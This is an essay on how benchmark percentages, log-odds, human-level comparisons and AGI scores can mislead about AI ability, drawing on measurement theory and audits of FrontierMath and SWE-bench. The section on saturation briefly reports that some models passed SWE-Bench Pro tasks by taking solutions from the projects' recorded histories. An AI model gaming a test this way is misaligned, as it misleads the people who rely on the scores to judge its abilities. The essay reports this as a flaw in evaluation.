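# Scales for comparing AI and human ability, and how percentages mislead

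## What a number must satisfy to measure ability

Most comparisons of AI systems with each other or with people are numerical. A company runs a new model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publishes the percentage of tasks the model got right. Journalists, forecasters and officials then turn these percentages into statements of amount, such as that one model is 3% behind another, twice as capable, or halfway to human level. Measurement theorists have long asked whether a test score can support such statements.

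Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, and they score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same test. Scores rose 23 points in the first year and 15 in the second, so progress in percentage points is slowing. Statisticians often convert chances of success to log-odds (formula below). The three models score 0, 1 and 2 on that scale, so progress is steady. Suppose also that each unit of log-odds corresponds to tasks four times as long. If the first model can handle tasks that take a person one hour, the second can handle four-hour tasks and the third sixteen-hour tasks, so progress in task length is accelerating.

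| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | 23 | 15 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of task, in hours | 1 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 12 |

Every row describes the same models giving the same answers. The same model is best in every row, but which year brought more progress depends on the row, and that is usually what people want to know. One could add more rows, such as one that counts errors. The models made 50, 27 and 12 errors per hundred questions, so the first step removed 46% of the errors and the second removed 56% of those that remained.

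### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Starting in 1932, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a human sensation such as loudness, but never agreed. Stevens, the Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale was the committee's test case, thought the dispute was about the meaning of the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

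An ordinal scale gives only rank. The usual example is Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. A mineral that scratches another gets the higher number, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Any ten increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well. Replacing one such set with another is an order-preserving transformation, which keeps every ranking but can stretch or shrink the gaps by any amount.

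On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. The step from 20°C to 30°C is half the step from 100°C to 120°C, and it is still half after conversion to Fahrenheit. Calling 20°C "twice as hot" as 10°C no longer works after conversion, because the temperatures become 68°F and 50°F. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has equal intervals and a true zero, like seconds, dollars or kelvins. In kelvins these temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

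Stevens offered a quick way to tell the types apart. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone adds a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still serves after someone squares or cubes every value, it is not even an interval scale.

According to *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021), a conclusion is therefore valid only if it stays true under every transformation the scale permits. For example, three minerals with Mohs numbers 2, 3 and 4 average 3, as do three minerals that all have the number 3. The Mohs scale permits replacing each number x with 2 to the power x, because this preserves the order, but the first group then averages 9.3 and the second 8. A comparison of averages is safe on an ordinal scale only where one group is at least as high as the other all the way along the range.

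If the test gives only the order of the three models, we can transform their scores, without changing that order, so that the second gain is a tenth of the first or ten times the first. Neither result can be ruled out from the scores alone.

Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not compute averages from them. He asked only for caution about the conclusions, not a ban, because averaging often led to useful results.

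### Points, percentages and odds

Some confusion about AI scores arises before any theory of scales, from mixing up percentage points and relative changes. A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus another, whereas a relative change divides that difference by the starting value. The third model in the example scores 15 points higher than the second. Its score is also 21% higher (15 divided by 73), and it makes 56% fewer mistakes (15 divided by 27). All three figures are correct, so "15% better" is at best ambiguous. The two measures differ most near the bottom of the range, where a model that goes from 2% to 4% gains two points and doubles its score.

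The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If p is the share of correct answers, then

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% gives odds of 1, whose natural logarithm is 0. At 73%, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the logarithm is about 1. At 88%, the odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and the logarithm is about 2. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

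Near the middle of the range, each percentage point adds almost the same amount of log-odds, but towards the ends each point adds more. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 units of log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, about six times as much for the same ten points. This fits the common feeling that cutting mistakes from eleven in a hundred to one is a bigger achievement than cutting them from fifty to forty, but the formula does not prove that feeling right.

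Percentages and log-odds both fail at the extremes. On a multiple-choice test with five options, blind guessing scores 20% on average, so a rise from 30% to 40% looks like an improvement of a third. Correcting for guessing, by subtracting 20 and dividing by the remaining 80 points, changes this to a rise from 12.5% to 25%, which is a doubling. If the answer key is wrong for five questions in a hundred, even a perfect candidate will score only about 95%, and a curve that flattens there reflects the errors in the key. Log-odds don't fix this, and they become infinite for a model that misses no questions, compared with 4.6 for a model that misses one in a hundred.

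Floor and ceiling effects, where scores bunch near zero or full marks, can make an improving model look stuck or two very unequal models look alike. A model that scores zero might have shown some ability on easier questions, and a model may still have more to learn after getting full marks.

### Lewis's argument

Besides the problems with their arithmetic, scores raise a further difficulty: hardly anyone cares about a score except as a measure of some ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), written with support from the research organisation Forethought, uses this concept to argue that no existing measure can show how much better one AI system is than another, or how fast AI in general is improving.

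Lewis begins by noting that calling a new model "a big leap", or saying that AI is hitting a wall, compares the sizes of two gains, which requires an interval scale. Saying that a model is "ten times better" also requires a true zero. A benchmark score meets both conditions if it is read only as a share of questions, since 20% of the questions is exactly twice 10%. But people make claims about things like software engineering or intelligence. Those claims require two inferences, first from the score to what the test examines, and then from that to what we actually care about.

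Lewis uses football as a comparison. Running speed is easy to measure on a ratio scale, so the first step is secure, but the second fails because a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer. With ball control, even the first step is uncertain, since equal gains on a skills test may not reflect equal gains in skill. Sprinting is one of the easier cases. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is, with minor caveats, half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time is very nearly what we mean by "fast".

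Test scores can rank people by ability fairly easily. If one pupil outscores another on a maths test, the first is probably better at maths, other things equal, as long as scores and ability tend to rise together. Measuring how much better requires far more. The score would have to follow the tested ability almost like a law of nature, and the tested ability would have to be nearly identical to the thing we care about. Suppose the pupils score 6 and 4 out of 10. The ratio of their scores is 1.5, while the ratio of their odds of a correct answer, 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, is 2.25. Nobody would conclude that the first pupil is 50% or 125% better at maths.

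The second step can distort the scale in either direction. An autopilot may be equally useless at every accuracy up to 99%, so that all its value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that attempts scientific discoveries may change the world with its first few successes, so that raising its success rate from 1% to 99% would add comparatively little. Lewis concludes that scores can roughly rank AI systems, but that plotting scores over time does not reveal the shape of progress in ability.

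The people who build these measures may agree with Lewis's post. One commenter there wrote that basically everyone who works on them does. This is weak evidence, but people can publish a benchmark without believing in a perfect scale.

The argument's claim about interval scales is close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the claim that only the order of scores is meaningful, which Lewis qualifies slightly in a footnote, granting that equal steps in ability are surely closer to equal steps on a well-made index than to equal steps on that index raised to the 250th power. People can also compare some gaps directly. For example, one can know that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, without having a unit of democracy.

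Larroulet Philippi argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, because researchers often know something about the size of the intervals without knowing that they are equal. For instance, they may know that no interval is three or more times as large as any other. If this is true of the points on a test, then a model that goes from 50% to 80% and then to 85% has slowed down. It gained 30 points and then 5, and even if each of the last 5 represents almost three times as much ability as each of the first 30, together they are equivalent to fewer than 15 of the earlier points. In the original example, the gains were 23 and 15 points. Those 15 could be equivalent to almost 45 of the earlier points, so we can't tell whether progress slowed.

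The bound has to come from knowledge outside the scores, and for most benchmarks nobody has that knowledge. Lewis replies that intervals become useful only when we have determined them almost completely. That seems too strict for lopsided cases like 30 against 5, but about right for the modest differences people mostly argue over.

### Natural and constructed units

Lizka Vaintrob, whose image of the benchmark as a funhouse mirror Lewis borrows, shares much of this scepticism but applies it more narrowly. Vaintrob distinguishes measures whose units exist independently of the test from measures whose units depend on how someone assembled it. The first kind includes hours of work, the profits an AI agent earns, and the time people save on a job with AI help. The result of a game also has units, fixed by the rules, but it is less informative about anything beyond the game.

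Most benchmarks report the fraction of tasks that a model completes, so the designer's choice of tasks determines how much ability a point represents. If many tasks cluster around one level of difficulty, a small improvement at that level produces a jump in the score.

Vaintrob illustrates this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that 60 similar problems required. The score is the same in both cases, so one has to look at the problems to find out which happened. The benchmark is then used more as a collection of test cases than as a measurement scale. Vaintrob would still use such scores to rank models loosely and to record when a model first manages a given kind of task, but not to claim that AI is more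 than halfway to any goal.

Lewis objects that a natural unit achieves only the first of the two steps. Reaction time has a natural unit, and people with faster reactions score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Lewis makes the same objection to indices that combine many benchmarks and to time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete), the measure Vaintrob trusts most.

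How much the objection matters depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how many hours of work an agent saves can use the hours directly. The objection matters when someone reads the hours as a measure of general capability, as people tend to do when such figures are cited outside technical papers.

### Michell's challenge to psychology

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute about people for decades. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) accuses psychometrics, the study of mental traits through tests, of assuming that abilities are quantities and never testing the assumption. The levels of a quantity must add up as well as have an order, and no psychological theory explains what would make one test question demand exactly double the ability of another. Michell also points out that scales based on the chance of success oddly get their spacing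 from error, as when strong candidates fail easy questions. Without any error, everyone would pass each question up to their own level and fail each one above it, and the results would give only a ranking.

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) answered an earlier form of the charge. They argued that it largely doesn't apply to item response theory, the family of statistical models that infer ability and difficulty from patterns of success and failure, because researchers check how well those models fit the data. Michell replies that test-makers usually discard the questions that fit badly, so a good fit among the rest proves little. Lewis doubts the puzzle about error for another reason. A question that candidates pass with varying probability carries more information than one with a sharp threshold, so a test without error may simply be less informative.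 This argument holds only if the variation comes from the ability itself rather than from the test conditions, which is the point in dispute.

### How temperature became measurable

Optimists reply with the history of the thermometer. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, traces how temperature measurement began with thermoscopes, which could show that one thing was hotter than another but not how much hotter. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometers followed only "Standards kept by each particular Workman", as quoted in NYU's lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*. Chang's book describes how scientists got from there to a real scale.

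People developing thermometers began with fixed points, events such as the boiling of water that always happen at the same temperature, or nearly so. Two thermometers marked at the same fixed points agreed there but still disagreed in between. Suppose a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer are each marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, with even divisions between. According to Chang's figures in the NYU notes, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. The warming from freezing to that point equals the warming from there to boiling on the mercury scale, but on the water scale the second is nearly three times the first. The three AI models present the same problem.

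No one could look up which liquid expands evenly with temperature, because that would require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement. Experimenters mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and checked which thermometer read closest to the midpoint they expected, although that expectation assumed that water takes up heat evenly. They also checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Eventually thermodynamics supplied an absolute scale that does not depend on any particular liquid. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* stresses that no single test settled the matter. Confidence grew slowly, as theory, instruments and successful predictions came to support each other.

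Another commenter on Lewis's post pointed out a limit to even this success. For someone cooling a quantum computer, removing one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, and the step from 10 to 100 kelvins might reasonably count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. Physics has a ratio scale of temperature but no scale of how much a degree matters, so Lewis's second step applies even here.

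It is unclear whether measures of AI could follow the same path. Larroulet Philippi finds that Michell's argument does not rule this out for human traits, because it describes the traits in a way that optimists need not accept. On this view, optimists still have to show that it can be done. Michell points out that temperature turned out to be a quantity, but other things that come in degrees may not.

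Lewis allows that AI is easier to study than human psychology in some ways, because models do not tire and experimenters can reset them or deliberately damage them to see what changes. But the differences between measuring AI and measuring temperature seem to outweigh these advantages. People broadly agreed about what was hot or cold before they had thermometers, but they disagree about how capable AI is. Most thermometric liquids expand in roughly the same way, whereas some measures of AI rise linearly and others exponentially. AI research also has very few fixed reference points like the boiling point of water. Benchmark designers choose new questions to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks keep changing along with the models they measure.

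## Percent correct: what a benchmark score says and hides

A percentage score is a weighted average. The designer of a benchmark chooses n tasks and gives each one a weight w. A task counts as s = 1 if the model succeeds and s = 0 if it fails, and the score is

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Most designers give every task the same weight, so the score is the share of tasks completed. Topics with more tasks therefore count more. In a benchmark with forty algebra problems and ten geometry problems, algebra counts four times as much as geometry.

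### How much a point is worth

FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, has a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller, harder set (Tier 4). The original version had 290 private problems in the main set and 48 in the harder one, going by the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, the Pro version of that model scores 0.7 points higher than the standard version on Tiers 1–3 and 4.2 points higher on Tier 4, which works out at two problems in each case.

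In the same announcement, GPT-5.5 leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 7.9 points on the main set and 12.5 on the harder one. Those same answers give an overall lead of 8.6 points if you pool all the problems, or 10.2 if you average the two sets' percentages.

The earlier example of one technique that solves 60 similar problems was hypothetical, but a newer benchmark has real clusters of similar problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 unproved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and a model earns credit for proving or disproving one. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single insight might settle all seven and add 10 percentage points to a model's score, although Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising.

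Three more conjectures are about the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians know it is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that it is 5 would settle all three conjectures, worth 4.4 points, while a proof that it is not 5 would settle only one, worth 1.5 points.

### Errors and odds

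As we saw with the log-odds formula, the same gain in percentage points can change the odds by different amounts. A model that improves from 50% to 59% raises its odds of success from 1 to 1.4 and makes 18% fewer mistakes, while one that improves from 90% to 99% raises its odds from 9 to 99 and makes 90% fewer mistakes.

The two gains are equally useful to someone who checks every answer and repairs the bad ones, since each saves nine repairs per hundred answers. Percentage points are the right unit for that person. Someone who wants to stop checking cares about how many mistakes would go uncorrected, and a drop from ten in a hundred to one may be enough to let them stop.

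Odds are the success rate divided by the error rate. At low scores they almost equal the success rate, so going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles them. At high scores they depend mostly on the error rate, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, also roughly doubles them. Using odds therefore means counting half as many failures by a strong model as equal to twice as many successes by a weak one.

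Low error rates are also hard to measure. A model that makes no mistakes on 500 tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The difference between 0.6% and 0.06% matters a great deal in long jobs.

### Chains of steps

If a job has k steps, each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent and nobody can repair them, then the whole job succeeds with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

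P(job succeeds) = pᵏ

At 95% reliability per step, a model completes a 20-step job about 36% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. If the error rate per step falls tenfold, the model can complete jobs roughly ten times as long half the time.

Agents can often check their work, which changes the numbers a lot. The last column of the table assumes that the agent notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success.

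| Reliability per step | 20 steps, no repair | 100 steps, no repair | 20 steps, with checks and one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 99.6% |

Better checks help more than extra retries. With 95% reliability per step and the same imperfect checks, going from one retry per step to unlimited retries raises success on the 20-step job only from 79% to 81%, because the agent never detects the remaining failures. If it detected every failure, one retry per step would raise success on the job to 95%. Neither checks nor retries help with steps that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

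The assumption of independence often fails too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 on the benchmark's main set 32 times. The model solved 29% of the problems on a single run. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 29% chance of success, two runs would have solved about half the problems at least once, and 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Instead, two runs solved 35% and 32 runs solved 46%, because failures were concentrated on particular problems, where trying again helped little. The model then failed all of another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems.

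That still doesn't prove that the model can't solve the ten problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It would then solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts, and Epoch AI calculates that it would need 709 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Each of the ten problems got 132 attempts, which would give only about a 12% chance.

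pᵏ can also underestimate success when failures are concentrated in certain jobs. If an agent is perfect on half of its jobs and 90% reliable per step on the other half, its average reliability is 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step jobs instead of the 36% given by the formula. The formula is best for showing how fast small error rates add up. Predicting what a particular agent will do requires knowing where its errors fall and whether it can notice them.

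### Flying a plane and looking for a proof

Lewis's contrast between autopilots and scientific discovery depends on how much damage a failure does. Suppose a success has probability p and value V, and a failure does damage L. Acting is worthwhile on average if pV > (1 − p)L, which means the odds of success must be greater than L/V. If a crash does a thousand times as much damage as a completed flight is worth, the odds must be better than 1,000 to 1, a success rate of about 99.9%. For a real airline, the ratio is much larger.

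A failed search for a proof wastes only the money spent on it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of their 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, for a score of 3%, and the other four models settled none. At $300 per attempt, a 3% success rate means a solution costs roughly $10,000, which is modest for a result that would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Raising the score from 3% to 6% would halve that cost, while raising it from 96% to 99% would cut the cost per solution by only 3%.

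This calculation works only if someone can tell the successes from the failures cheaply. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, models must write their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read the failures. Checking ordinary written proofs takes far more work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. If a human check cost $2,000 and every failed attempt produced a plausible-looking proof, the cost per solution at a 3% success rate would rise from $10,000 to about $77,000.

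The chance of success varied widely between problems, so 3% is not the chance of solving each one. In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, GPT-6 Astra solved its original two problems again, one in six out of six attempts and the other in four out of four. It also solved three new ones, including a question from 1931 that is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems and would count for the same 1.5 points as any other. It failed in all 172 further attempts on 56 of the remaining problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

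A low score also doesn't show how soon the remaining problems will be solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, less than three months after the list was drawn up. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

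The arithmetic of chained steps also underlies a well-known argument about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, the next large model might do things no earlier trend had suggested.

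Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by the scoring. Suppose three models of increasing size answer arithmetic questions with ten-digit answers, and get each digit right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If errors in different digits are independent and only fully correct answers count, the models score 0.1%, 11% and 60%. Progress appears to speed up, with gains of 11 points and then 49, even though accuracy per digit rises by 30 points and then only 15. On a test of a hundred questions, the smallest model would probably score zero and seem unable to do arithmetic at all.

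Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the sudden jump became a fairly smooth rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than nine in ten of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring rules that gave no credit for near misses. The researchers also produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

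Later work has argued that some of the jumps are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) uses an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule does not remove that limit. This shows that real thresholds can exist, but the task was built to have one, so we can infer little from it about how many of the jumps in BIG-Bench reflected real thresholds.

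*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that finer scoring smooths out some jumps but not others. Sometimes models that differ only in their random starting points split into two groups, one that has the ability and one that lacks it, with few in between. The average over many such models can rise gradually even though each model changes abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a sudden rise in the underlying ability. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes what the user needs. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is wrong, and a model that goes from 11% to 60% of sums fully correct has become much more useful, even if its accuracy per digit improved smoothly. Accuracy per digit is the better measure for predicting that change.

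### Saturation and faulty answer keys

Most benchmarks stop being informative, or become "saturated", before scores reach 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much more than 93%. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them may be noise.

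SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, ran into the same trouble. It consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in 2024, wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

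OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case, the hidden tests called a function by a name missing from the task description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

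If those 82 tasks are impossible and all the others are sound, the highest legitimate score is about 84%. Over the last six months, failures measured against a maximum of 100% fell from 25.1% to 19.1%, a drop of about a quarter. Measured against 84%, they fell from roughly 9% to 3%, a drop of about two thirds. Error rates and odds exaggerate small differences near the top of the scale, so a wrong maximum distorts them most.

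But the models may have gained those last points by remembering answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the official solutions from memory. Faulty tests had been lowering the scores while memorised answers had been raising them, and nobody could separate the two effects from the percentage alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

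OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Yet the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the 70% limit one might expect if 30% of the tasks were broken.

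Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that miss part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. Copying may also contribute. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were taking solutions from the projects' recorded histories. A broken task can therefore raise or lower a score, and subtracting the percentage of broken tasks from 100 gives the true maximum only if none of them can be passed.

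In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that no more than about 10% of FrontierMath's problems were faulty. An audit the following year found errors in 42%, and in June 2026 Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score went up, while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Some of the problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs may have had wrong answers in the answer key.

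## Percent of human level, and how wide the human range is

Saying that AI has reached some percentage of human level can mean at least four things. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly and the typical adult answers 80. The model's score is 75% of the human score. If 15% of adults score below 60, the model is at the 15th percentile. If the test covers ten subjects and the model does as well as the typical adult in four of them, it has matched 40% of the abilities tested. If last year's model answered 40 questions correctly, this year's model has covered half the distance from that score to human level.

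The first figure is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. If each question has four options, correcting both scores for guessing lowers the figure from 75% to 64%. The percentile requires only a ranking, so any transformation that preserves order leaves it unchanged, but it depends on which people are in the comparison and can't show how far a model is beyond the best of them. The share of abilities depends on how someone has divided and weighted the abilities, and on the pass mark for each. The share of the distance requires an interval scale and a starting point. If the starting point is an earlier model that scored 50, this year's model has covered only a third of the distance.

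### Hanson's survey

The economist Robin Hanson used the share of the distance to human ability to make a forecast. Hanson had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993 and returned to the field's conference on uncertainty in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that probability-related research had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other attendees who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, leaving 180 to 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that, at current rates, human level was probably a hundred years away or more, possibly many hundreds.

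Hanson kept asking experts the question at workshops and private events until 2017. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a table kept by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists the answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, which covers problems like timetabling, had already passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years before, because in hindsight people can always define a field by the parts that went well.

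Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, objected to the sample, citing "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of respondents not chosen by an objective rule. In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed a larger and better sample of machine learning researchers, asking how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) converts both sets of answers into waiting times by dividing the years worked by the fraction covered, then subtracting the years worked.

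| Respondents | Number | Median implied wait from 2020, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The method gives estimates from a few decades to almost four centuries, and much of the difference is associated with how long respondents had worked in the field. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, which would lower the average rate over a long career, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The arithmetic may also contribute. An answer of "10%" implies 45 more years if it comes from someone with five years in the field, and 180 if it comes from someone with twenty. If people tend to pick a similar small fraction whatever their experience,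 the implied wait grows in proportion to the length of their careers.

People who answered for a narrower subfield also implied a longer wait (44 years) than people who answered for machine learning as a whole (32 years). This is odd, because one would expect the whole to take at least as long as its parts.

### The three premises

Hanson's inference assumes that the distance to human level can be measured, that progress toward that level is steady, and that human level is a single point on the scale.

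None of the respondents had a unit for measuring the distance to human-level ability. They also had to guess where that level was, and *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that it keeps moving. Each time AI masters something, such as recognising images or writing essays, people realise how much else human-level ability involves, so the goal recedes almost as fast as the field advances. Researchers who have covered half the distance they once had in mind could then honestly report a tenth. Hanson's instruction to use the old conception of the field prevents this only if people can remember what they thought twenty years ago.

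The most harmful assumption was that progress would be steady. Suppose a field has come 5% of the way in twenty years, and its rate of progress doubles every five years. At a constant rate it would need another 380 years, but with the doubling it needs only about 21. The acceleration would be easy to miss at first, because even the most recent five years would have covered less than 3% of the total distance.

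Language is the clearest test. At a constant rate, Cardie's answer in 2013 put human level another 80 years away, and the field would have been about a third of the way there by 2025. Henry Kautz gave language 10% in 2016, which would have implied 180 years at a constant rate, though he saw progress accelerating. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on a set of tests, described below, that takes a well-educated adult as its standard. Those tests don't cover everything a specialist in 1993 would have wanted from language processing, but a field only a third of the way to human level should not have produced that result. Hanson's forecast assumed "current rates", and it failed because the rates changed.

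The third premise fails even without any forecast. AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but Faltings and Dollar judged one of their subfields to be long past that level and the other to have hardly started toward it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant AI, which is superhuman in some applications and far below human level in others.

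Human level may not be a single point on a scale, even for one task. Eye doctors check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson estimates that the average specialist catches 82% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88% of cases but cleared only 84% of healthy eyes. Whether that is above or below human level depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with raising a false alarm.

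### The AGI score

Counting abilities avoids the need to measure a distance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. Each ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

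| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's points are split among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering things like stories and 3 for recalling material exactly. Evaluators grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two careful people can arrive at different totals.

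Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained are for seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all. Whether those should count for a third of the progress between the two models depends on which abilities are on the list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which uses these scores as data, the psychologists' own list has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones such as smell and touch. If those six counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would be 36%. If instead the six stayed out and the two kinds of long-term memory were treated as one ability, scored at their average, the total would be 61%.

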